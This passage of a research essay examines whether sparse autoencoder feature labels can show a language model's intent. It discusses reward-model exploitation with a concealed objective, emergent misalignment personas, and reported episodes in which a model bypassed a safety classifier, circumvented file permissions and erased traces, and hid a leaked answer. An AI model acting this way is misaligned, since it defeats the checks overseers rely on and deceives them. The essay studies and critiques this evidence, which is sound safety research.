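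The SAE may create some of the unexplained part itself, and the abstract of the journal version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a category for this called "introduced error". This matters for labels because the error has to cancel any false activation. If a "deception" feature wrongly takes the value 2, the reconstruction contains $2\mathbf{d}_i$ that the activation lacks, so the error must contain $-2\mathbf{d}_i$. The later layers receive the sum of the reconstruction and the error, so no deception content reaches them, even though a person reading the list of active features would see some.

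A general-purpose dictionary also leaves out content that a specialized one could represent. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. Their errors were smaller and less linearly predictable than those of general-purpose SAEs, which had missed linear structure that a dictionary could have learned. A dictionary trained on ordinary web text may leave out some of what a model represents when it works as an agent or negotiates with a customer.

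Both parts of the error affect the model's output. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to how much they had restored. They also cite a 2024 finding by Gurnee, who replaced activations in GPT-2 with either SAE reconstructions or random vectors equally far from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did.

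The gap between the effects of SAE errors and random changes may not mean that SAEs discard exactly what the model needs most. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared in two follow-up studies that moved the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. A random direction probably has little to do with anything the model computes. SAE errors therefore seem to disturb the model about as much as differences between real texts do, so one can't dismiss them as noise.

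### Error terms in feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, responded by including the errors in the explanation. They wanted to find which features a small model, Pythia 70M, uses to choose verb forms, for instance whether "The athlete that the managers like" continues with "does" or "do". They treated each feature and each error term as a node in a graph. They estimated how the verb choice would change if a node took the value it has in a matching sentence with a different subject, such as "athletes". They kept the nodes with large effects, whether or not anyone could interpret them.

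To test such a circuit, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $\emptyset$ is a circuit with no nodes. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, even though the SAEs' errors were only 1% to 15% of the variance.

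Later circuits also left a large part of the computation unexplained. The survey describes a 2025 study in which Ameisen and colleagues analyzed an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate the model's computations across several layers. In the resulting graphs, 39% of the weighted influence ran through error nodes, which have no labels. With a separate dictionary for each layer, the share was 63%. These percentages measure influence in a graph, so they can't be compared directly with unexplained variance.

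In 2026, researchers who edit features commonly leave the error unchanged. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) adds it back so that an edit doesn't degrade the model in other ways. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) hold it fixed while they remove different subsets of a prompt's 16 most active features. Adding up the features' individual effects ranked the subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 across 18 combinations of model and task. When they combined steering directions on MMLU-Pro, a harder question-answering benchmark, the correlation was 0.587, rising to 0.779 when they included interactions between pairs.

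Leaving the error in place makes sense if the aim is to change one thing at a time, but the experiment then measures what the features do while the error has its usual effect. If lowering a "deception" feature stops a lie, the feature mattered in that setting, but the error may have mattered just as much.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs lose information that a safety monitor would need. They trained probes on layer 20 activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful user requests, even disguised ones.

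The training data combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks (text designed to get a model to comply) to some harmful requests. They also made some alarming requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final, harder test used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and new ways of making a request innocent, such as asking the model to repeat it in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples and the test had 3,850.

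A linear probe on the raw activations reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the harder test. No single SAE feature fit even the training data well. A probe using about 20 features did, and it also did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the harder test. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the raw-activation probe.

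This result could be due to using only a few features, so the researchers also trained probes on the whole reconstruction. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than probes trained on the raw activations.

| Data | Original SAE | SAE fine-tuned on chat |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.00087 | 0.0013 |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| New datasets and jailbreaks | 0.048 | 0.039 |

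On familiar data, the error seemed to contain almost nothing important. On unfamiliar data, the AUROC fell by 0.048 to about 0.95, which means ranking one pair in 20 wrongly instead of about one in 1,000. An auditor who tested the SAE only on familiar attacks would have found no problem.

It is less clear why this happened. A linear probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ splits exactly into a part that reads the features and a part that reads the error:

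$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Comparing the two parts on the harder test would show directly how much the raw probe relied on the error. Smith and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions and that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. Harmful intent is a property of the user's request, so these results don't measure how much an SAE loses about the model's own aims.

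The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The researchers had learned from SAE features that only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. They corrected such differences before training, which also helped the raw probe. They still made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing other negative results alongside their own. They expect SAEs to help with exploring unexplained failures, a position close to that of Peng and colleagues.

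Some other comparisons between SAE probes and raw probes give similar results. According to the survey, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found SAE probes worse on average when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the same first authors, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. But Moustafa and colleagues found SAE features about as good as raw activations for detecting lies in Gemma 2 27B. How much an SAE loses evidently depends on the concept and the dictionary, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

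### A goal that the features leave out

Suppose that whenever the car dealer's model hides a fault, features for sales talk and polite reassurance are active. A researcher concludes that it is imitating sales copy. Now suppose the model hides a fault if a certain score is above zero, and that the score adds up like this:

| | Fixed part | Features | Error | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
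| Ordinary buyer | −3 | +2 | +2 | +1 | Hides the fault |
| Buyer who will bring a mechanic | −3 | +2 | −1 | −2 | Admits it |

If 95% of the buyers in the researcher's transcripts are ordinary, the explanation is right 95% of the time. It fails on the buyers who could catch the model out, whose conversations are the best evidence that the model avoids detection. The information about the mechanic is in the reconstruction error, so examining the features more closely wouldn't help.

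The reconstruction error can also contain an innocent explanation for the model's behavior. A "concealment" feature might be active in every conversation where the model omits a fault, while the information that the fault has already been repaired is in the error. A researcher who looked only at the features would then conclude that the model intended to conceal the fault, when it was giving correct information.

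An SAE usually covers a single layer, as in Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, and the deciding computation might not be in that layer's activation. It could happen in a later layer, or it could happen earlier on another token, with attention bringing in the result later. In either case, explaining 100% of the variance at the chosen layer and token would not reveal it.

A dictionary can also represent something in a form that obscures how the model uses it. The survey describes evidence that models arrange days of the week in a circle, although researchers dispute what the circle means. An SAE represents activations as sums of fixed directions, so it may cover a curve with several features that each match a short piece of it. If a model represented the buyer's suspicion on such a curve, the features might have unconnected labels such as "polite question" and "mention of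 a lawyer", and the labels would not show that the model was tracking one quantity.

Even a feature with the correct direction may not help if it doesn't fire. The survey describes a toy experiment by Bal (2026) in which 22 known features had close matches in the dictionary. In a well-trained dictionary, two of the matching SAE features never fired when they should have, and in a degraded one, up to 17 never did. This is another possible reason why the "deception" features didn't fire in the game of Secret Hitler. The information they missed may be in the error rather than in a more specific feature that absorbed it. A researcher with a deception probe could check both by measuring how much of the probe's score comes from the error and how much from each active feature.

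### Removing the error and putting it back

The missing variance may have nothing to do with the behaviour in question, because most of an activation concerns things like grammar and position, which can be irrelevant to a given choice. According to the survey, Braun and colleagues found an SAE that devoted 593 features to the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction. Changing that direction had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output as well as its later activations used only two features there.

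A small share of the variance can also have a large effect on the model's output. The survey describes a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues that used no SAE, but separated out the part of a concept's representation most closely connected to the model's future words. This part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. So the variance an SAE leaves unexplained, if it is 19%, could be harmless or could include everything that matters to a decision.

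An experiment can show how much a given behaviour depends on the error by passing on only the reconstruction. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) reports this test on a system that detects defects in images. The system's AUROC averaged 0.872 over 40 categories with the error and 0.837 without it, so the error contained some useful information, but the features contained most of it.

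For language models, a common measure of reconstruction quality is the share of the loss recovered, which compares the loss after inserting the reconstruction with the loss after deleting the activation. If the normal loss is 2, deletion raises it to 12, and the reconstruction gives 2.5, the recovery is 95%. But the percentage is high partly because deletion does so much damage. The average is also barely affected by a lie that the model tells once in 1,000 conversations, so the test has to measure the behaviour itself.

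*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a study from an AI Safety Camp project, measured it for the choice of verbs. The study used Gemma 2 2B and sentences like those of Marks and colleagues, such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers first noticed that $F$ was unreliable when the model had no clear preference, because the denominator was then close to zero. For one circuit of about 1,000 nodes, removing the sentences where this happened lowered the average $F$ from 0.83 to 0.53.

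On the remaining sentences, they set the residual-stream errors at the last word to their averages in all but the last two layers, which reduced $F$ to 0.13. They then restored 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, and $F$ rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. The errors therefore seem to matter largely because the model uses them to compute features in later layers.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes the damage as completely repaired in its summary, but that happened only in a variant in which the researchers set the errors to zero and restored 100 features. What the errors contained is also uncertain. The researchers suggest intermediate steps that the model spreads over several layers, ordinary features that the SAEs missed, or older versions of features that the model still uses. In the comments, a reader proposed that removing the errors might just give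 the later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. The researchers replied that inserting only the error from a sentence with a different subject moved the model toward the other verb, which suggests that the error carries information about the sentence.

Even if all 25 restored features had accurate labels, including one for a plural subject, they would not explain how the model identified the subject as plural. Similarly, a feature for concealing a fault could have an accurate label while the reason it became active was in an earlier layer's reconstruction error. Attributing a goal to the model requires knowing that reason.

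The same method could test the explanation that the dealer's model imitates sales copy. If the model hides the fault in 80 of 100 runs with the error present and in 78 with it removed, the error at that layer is probably not needed for the concealment. If the number falls to 30, either the error contained something relevant or removing it disrupted the model in general. To tell which, the researchers could shift the activation by the same amount in a direction taken from an unrelated text. They could also take a conversation with an ordinary buyer, keep its features, and replace its error with the error from an otherwise identical conversation in which the buyer will bring a mechanic. If the model then discloses the fault, the error carried the information about the mechanic.

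## A planted objective and a toxic persona: labels checked against a known cause

In the cases so far, nobody knew for certain why the model behaved as it did, so researchers could check a label only against more text or more steering. Other researchers cause the behaviour themselves. They train a model to misbehave, keep a copy from before that training, and check whether the features that changed have labels that fit the training.

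### A model trained to please reward models

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. These predictions have systematic biases, which a language model can learn to exploit. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit such biases and conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that some of the teams, who hadn't known about the behaviour, used SAEs to identify it and trace it to the training data.

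That is a success for SAEs, since the teams didn't know which concept to look for. But the training documents describe the biases in plain English, so a team that had traced the behaviour to them no longer needed to rely on a feature's label. The SAE's training data also included those documents, which probably made it more likely to have features for what they describe.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and published the resulting model. The training had three stages:

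1. They trained Llama on synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them.
2. They had the model write six answers to each prompt, four of them under an instruction to maximize the reward model's score. They then trained it to prefer the two answers that exploited the most biases over the two that exploited the fewest. They left five biases out of this stage.
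3. They had Claude interrogate the model about its objective, and trained the model to prefer responses that hid it.

After the third stage the model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues then looked for traces of the objective using Goodfire's SAE for Llama, which had not been trained on the documents. They summed each feature's activity at the marker that opens the assistant's turn across all the second-stage prompts and examined the 20 most active features.

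One of these, feature 30277, fires where the model exploits a bias, such as when it adds a country's population in parentheses, uses needless decimals, recommends a film or urges the user to vote. It also fires on the synthetic documents. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a common mechanism for these behaviors and connected it with the information about reward models in those documents.

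Choosing a label for the feature is harder. Sheshadri and colleagues summarize it as related to reinforcement learning, but in the original Llama it fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and machine learning is only one of its topics. An automated describer might well have called it "technical terminology", and an auditor skimming the labels for something suspicious would then have passed over it. Sheshadri and colleagues recognized it because they knew the biases, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

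The feature might also track something simpler, such as added facts and figures, although that would not explain the films or the voting. One could ask the original Llama to add the same things to its answers and check whether the feature fires. The study reports no steering with the feature, so we don't know whether it helps cause the behaviour.

### Forty-three features for concealment

An independent researcher used the published model to look for features related to concealing the objective, and reported the results in a forum post. The third stage of training had produced 3,573 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, with one response hiding the objective and the other admitting it. The researcher ran each response through the model, averaged the activations over its tokens, and compared the values of all 65,536 features between the two kinds of response. About 3,300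 features could pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the researcher required a p-value below 0.05/65,536, or about 0.8 in a million, and 43 features met that threshold.

Feature 6725 fires on phrases like "As an AI language model, I'm designed to", and feature 53054 fires on replies that praise the question and then avoid it. These stock phrases resemble the cue words that can make a feature seem to represent reasoning. Their source is known because Sheshadri and colleagues obtained the concealing responses by telling the model to lie about its habits and never mention reward models.

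The researcher ran three controls. The first repeated the analysis on the second-stage pairs, which differ in how many biases they exploit but not in whether they hide anything. The concealment features showed no difference there, so they aren't general signs of a model that exploits reward models.

The effect vanished in the second control, which included the whole conversation. According to the post, this means the signal is confined to the response, but dilution could also explain it. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so if the response is a fifth of the text, averaging over the whole conversation shrinks the difference between the two to about a fifth of its size, while the variation between conversations remains.

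The third control ran the original Llama on the same responses, and a follow-up post did the same with the model as it was after each stage of training. The table shows how much more active four of the features were on concealing responses than on confessing ones.

| Feature | Original Llama | After the documents | After training to exploit biases | After training to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
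| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The follow-up concludes that the features for deflecting questions, 53054 and 6725, emerge only when the model is trained to conceal its objective. This fits 6725 fairly well. But 53054 already had half of its final difference in the original Llama, which had no planted objective to hide and was only processing text it had not written.

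This is one researcher's correlational work, without any steering, and it contains some errors. The post lists five features as passing its threshold, but one has a p-value of about 4.5 in a million, which is too high to pass. The tests also treat the paired responses as unrelated. The features may well be useful for recognizing how this model avoids questions, but calling them "concealment" features suggests that they would also fire on a differently worded lie, which nobody has tested.

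### An objective or a collection of habits

We know the training data, but we still have to ask what the model learned from it. It certainly stored a description of the objective, because before the third stage it could explain that its film recommendations came from a bias in reward models. It also learned more than separate habits, because the second stage made it exploit the five omitted biases more often too, even though it knew of them only from the documents.

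A model that pursues high reward should also exploit biases it has just learned about, especially if they are reward models' biases. Sheshadri and colleagues gave models news articles, one of which revealed a preference, such as one for bullet points. They attributed the preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The model in the original study, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, complied more when the preference was attributed to reward models, and this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. For Llama, the difference grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

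The forum researcher did a similar test on the Llama version, with 750 responses for each kind of evaluator. The model followed the stated preference 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers. The scoring was crude because it counted any answer with more than three line breaks as using bullet points. The test also had no baseline, so we can't tell how often the model would have used them anyway.

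The evidence that the model pursues a goal is therefore stronger for Haiku than for Llama, even though the researchers planted the same objective in both. Feature 30277, which comes from the Llama model, is reasonable evidence that a description of reward-model biases has become linked to the habits it describes, but the behaviour does not support a label as strong as "wants high reward".

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

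In the second case, researchers knew what training had caused the behaviour, but the result was unexpected. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, for example, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

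To find out what else the training had changed, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by the change in average activation:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They averaged this change over nine misaligned models, took the 1,000 features that had risen most, and steered GPT-4o with each of them. They kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models also reduced the misalignment. The researchers interpreted the features only after these tests, so they knew that each one affected the behaviour before they named it. With Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers had started from a concept such as deception and looked for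 features to match.

The strongest was feature 10, which Wang and colleagues called "toxic persona". Its top-activating passages in web text are mostly quotations from unpleasant people, including a German fighter pilot who laughs about shooting at houses. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character, and steering GPT-4o with it makes the model answer like a comically evil character.

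OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, uses the label "misaligned persona" for apparently the same feature. The pilot is again the first example. Another is a character in Harry Potter fan fiction who schemes to make Harry marry her, which is toxic behavior but has little to do with AI. A reader who sees a feature labeled "misaligned persona" fire will probably think of an AI with bad aims, while "toxic persona" suggests a way of talking.

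Among the models tested, the change in the feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although misaligned answers didn't appear until 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This rise could be an early warning, or the feature may rise when nothing has gone wrong. GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks is some evidence that it's an early warning. That model scored 0% on the same misalignment test even though its feature 10 had risen, but in other tests it more often removed safety checks and gave confident answers that required tools it didn't have.

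But steering with feature 10 didn't increase the false answers about tools. The feature with the second-largest effect on those answers fires on conversations in which one character deceives another. Wang and colleagues labeled it "deception", and here the label fits both the text that activates the feature and its effect.

### A character, or something the character wants

Most of the ten features concern a manner of speaking. Four labels mention sarcasm, and others concern fiction, understatement and scathing reviews. Their effects also differ. Feature 10 makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, even though the bad-advice models had learned to write falsehoods. Reasoning models provide evidence for personas that doesn't depend on an SAE. After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, some of their written reasoning mentioned taking on another role,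 such as a "bad boy persona".

The evidence fits a model playing a type of character much better than a model pursuing a goal. A model with the goal of harming its users would do more harm by giving plausible bad advice than by telling them to rob a bank, since hardly anyone would do that. But if a model has access to tools while it plays a villain, it could still cause the harm a villain would.

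Later work at OpenAI found a weakness in choosing features by how much they changed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features that change most need not cause the behaviour. They instead estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular answer:

$$\delta_i = -(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\bigl((\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\bigr)$$

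Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the loss on that answer, so $\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ is negative if moving along the feature's direction makes the answer more likely. The second factor is how far the activation in that direction is above its average. A feature with $\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i = -0.01$ and an activation 10 above average scores 0.1, while one with −0.5 and 2 scores 1. The researchers averaged the score over tokens and subtracted the score for an acceptable answer to the same prompt. More of the top 100 features chosen this way could steer the model toward or away from misalignment.

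Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to a model trained on inaccurate health information and to one that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both cases, and steering with it increased each behaviour the most, by 53% and 40%. GPT-5 described the text that most activates the feature as long political argument, and the text it produces as aggressive and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose the label "provocative". With less evidence, someone might have labelled it a misalignment feature, based on the first model alone, or a political feature, based only on the passages that most activate it.

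OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some of the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice relate to helpful assistants and contribute to aligned behaviour. A search for sinister labels among the features whose activation rose would miss these.

### The same comparison in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice about the same subject, instead of with the model before training. This is a better control because an earlier, informal study of two of these models had found that many misalignment-related features also rise after training on good medical advice, though by less.

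Most of the 200 features that rose furthest had nothing to do with alignment, so Vetter and colleagues used the labels to choose candidates. They looked for labels about jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery among these features, and for labels about safety or refusal among the features that had fallen. They then steered with 126 candidates, 25 of which made a well-behaved model give misaligned but coherent answers.

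The researchers also steered with 50 random features per model from the same group of 200, which makes this a test of the labels. The table shows the average rate of misaligned answers at each feature's best setting.

| Model | Chosen by label | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The labels were informative, but four out of five candidates still didn't have the effect. How far a feature had risen didn't predict its effect either. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature labeled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from the bad-advice training itself. But the model sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical, which again sounds more like playing a role than intending harm. The strongest feature in Gemma 2 was labeled "Prescriptive Gender Morality",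 which few people would have looked for.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents to learn where these features come from. The documents that most activated each of 23 features included many villains, abusers and people who dominate others. They then trained each model on the top 1,000 documents for one of its features. The feature's activation rose in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight of them the increase ranked among the 200 largest. But the models tended to produce something like web text rather than coherent malicious answers, so a rise in such a feature doesn't by itself show that a model has become misaligned.

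Question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from similar documents did cause some misalignment, up to 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. Both the content of the documents and the form in which it is presented evidently matter.

### Why a known history helps, and why it is rare

Suppose a dictionary has 500 features with sinister labels, and five of them help cause a behaviour. A researcher who picks one by its label has a 1% chance of being right. If she also knows which features became more active during the training that caused the behaviour, she can discard most of the irrelevant ones. If this leaves four of the five and 20 of the other 495, her chance rises to 4 in 24, or 17%. She can then test 24 features by steering instead of 500.

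The car dealer would have this kind of history if he had fine-tuned his model on one salesman's conversations and kept the earlier version. He would also need a version trained on an honest salesman's conversations, because training on any sales talk will raise features for selling. If the "deception" feature rose only in the version trained on the first salesman, and lowering it made the model admit to the gearbox fault, the label would have good support. He would still need to test the model with the buyer who trusts only sellers who admit faults to find out whether it was trying to make sales.

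People who examine a finished model seldom have any of this. The developers of the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied haven't published their pre-training data, so the team used the million web documents as a substitute. Even a developer with all the data has usually trained the model on many things at once, and has no second version that differs only in the suspected part of the training. Wang and colleagues admit that their case was easy. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, and they already knew the behaviour and which prompts brought it out. They say an SAE made for the original model may no longer be adequate after longer training.

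They also tried ranking features by how much they rose on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts. Feature 10 and three of the sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But to learn which of the 100 mattered, the researchers would have had to steer the model and look for some particular misbehaviour. The method of Dupre la Tour and Mossing doesn't need an earlier version of the model, but it needs bad answers to compare with good ones, so it can't be used on a motive that has never shown in an answer. Carlsmith expects a schemer to have this kind of motive.

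## Concealment and guilt features in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners because the model was unusually good at breaking into software. Early versions had sometimes broken rules during internal use and, in rare cases, hidden it. Nobody had planted an objective in this model, so Anthropic had no known cause to check its feature labels against. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) nevertheless used SAE features as evidence that the model often recognized its misconduct as misconduct.

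### How Anthropic chose the features and flagged transcripts

Anthropic trained an SAE on a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). The researchers used an automated pipeline to build pairs of texts with and without a given concept. They used these pairs to find features for concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. They added features that had caught their attention in individual transcripts.

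This is contrastive selection, which can favor features that respond to cue words. Anthropic shows the top-activating passages for each feature it presents and the words the feature most promotes, but it doesn't report the features' specificity or sensitivity.

The researchers periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A pipeline built on Claude clustered the flagged transcripts. The researchers then removed clusters where a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. They filtered the rest for concerning behaviour and read the worst cases themselves.

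With this threshold, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, regardless of their content. If Anthropic monitored 50 independent features, $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$ of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag. Longer transcripts are also more likely to be flagged, because they have more chances to reach a high maximum. If every token were equally likely to cross the threshold, a single feature would flag 39% of transcripts 50 times as long as those in the calibration set. Anthropic used flags to decide which transcripts to read, and they are useful for that, but a flag is weak evidence of misconduct.

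Removing the clusters about reading and fiction makes sense, but the remaining examples can't show that a feature distinguishes the model from a character, because the filter kept only examples of the model's own conduct. A "strategic manipulation" feature that also fires on a novel about a con man, for instance, represents manipulation by anyone.

In one of these examples, the "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored. It eventually found files with the grading criteria. The search commands are good evidence that the model was looking for this information, but they don't establish whether it was being manipulative. It would help to know how often the feature fires when a model searches for files it is supposed to find.

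### Guilt about emptied files

In another training episode, the model had to delete files as part of a code change. Because of a bug in the setup, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it considered doing this, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active.

Anthropic accepts that emptying the files was a valid solution. But it worries that training on such an episode could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction, "which the model internally represents as morally wrong", and lead to worse behaviour elsewhere.

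The behaviour gives little reason to suspect guilt. The task required removing the files, and the tool was missing by accident, not because someone had forbidden the model to use it. The feature may respond to something else, such as destroying text or settling for a poor substitute. It may also accurately represent the concept of guilt and activate because people often describe workarounds apologetically, even if the model has not judged its own action to be wrong.

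One could run the same task again with a message saying that the deletion tool is broken and that emptying the files is fine. The feature's activation should drop if it tracks a judgement of wrongdoing, but stay about the same if it tracks the destruction of text. Lowering the feature's activation in the original task would show whether it affects what the model does. Anthropic presents the episode as an example of what its monitoring found, and reports neither test.

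### A workaround with secrecy features active

In a third episode, a safety classifier separate from the model blocked it from writing a script with a setting that skips permission checks. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, and a "policy violation" feature fired. The model then planned to leave the setting out but let the user add it when starting the script, and to explain this in a comment. As it wrote out the plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, although the text mentioned none of these. The classifier blocked this version too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

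In its detailed analysis, Anthropic interprets the features as tracking that the model was circumventing a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". Someone who saw only the labels would probably conclude that the model knew it was doing wrong and tried to hide it. One reason for Anthropic's more cautious interpretation is the output of a second tool, the activation verbalizer, which describes activations in ordinary language. It described the task as legitimate, and leaving the setting to the user as "the right call".

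The behaviour fits this interpretation. The plan may have been a way to get past the classifier, but a comment telling the user what to add hides nothing from the user. The secrecy features may also have activated because programmers call passwords and keys "secrets", and scripts often receive them at launch in much the same way. Testing the features on a harmless script that receives a password this way would show whether they respond to such code.

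Anthropic's summary of the assessment is less cautious. It includes what appears to be the same episode in a list of cases where the model covered its tracks. It then says features for concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion indicated that these versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". The summary doesn't mention that the evidence for one of the listed cases also suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate.

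### Two cover-ups

Anthropic examined two other episodes, both from internal coding sessions, in which features weren't the only evidence for concealment. In the first, the model had to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. It got around this by changing a configuration file, called its own approach "sneaky", and designed the change to remove itself after use. According to a comment in the code, this would keep later file comparisons clean.

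The transcript shows that the model bypassed a restriction and removed the traces, and the word "sneaky" suggests that it represented the method as underhanded. It is less clear whether the model removed the traces to avoid detection or to be tidy, and Anthropic calls the model's stated reason technically plausible. The features could help settle this. Features for backdoors and malware were active during the planning, and features for strategic manipulation were active during the cleanup. But code that gains extra permissions and then deletes itself looks like malware whatever the author's reasons. A fairer test would compare it with an authorized script that removes its own temporary changes. If the manipulation features were inactive on that script, their activity during the cleanup would be stronger evidence that the model was trying to avoid detection.

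In the second episode, the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked value without saying where it came from. It also widened the confidence interval around the value, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

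In this case, the model's written reasoning is direct evidence that it meant to avoid suspicion, and the omission is consistent with that intent. Features labeled as avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation also fired, but this supports their labels more than it establishes the motive. The support for the labels is limited too, because the model had just been writing about how its answer would look, and a feature for the general topic of suspicion would also have fired.

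Two of Anthropic's conclusions about this episode depend more heavily on features. No concerning feature was active when the model ran the broad search, which Anthropic takes to suggest that the search was an accident. It probably was, but a feature's inactivity is weak evidence unless its sensitivity has been measured. Later, the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional, and features for rationalizing theft and "just following orders" fired. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But if the search was an accident, the excuse was true, at least about the search, and a feature that responds to excuses could fire whether or not they are honest.

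Neither episode requires a hidden goal to explain it. Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means, including concealment. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool, and found none by the final version of the model.

Another experiment suggests that some of this behaviour came from the text the model had learned to predict. Anthropic cut transcripts off just before a misaligned action and had both the final model and the base model, which had not been through post-training, continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often than the base model, but concealed things modestly less often. The base model had no assistant training that could have given it a motive to hide things from users. It was continuing transcripts that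 may already have pointed towards a cover-up, a complication Anthropic notes.

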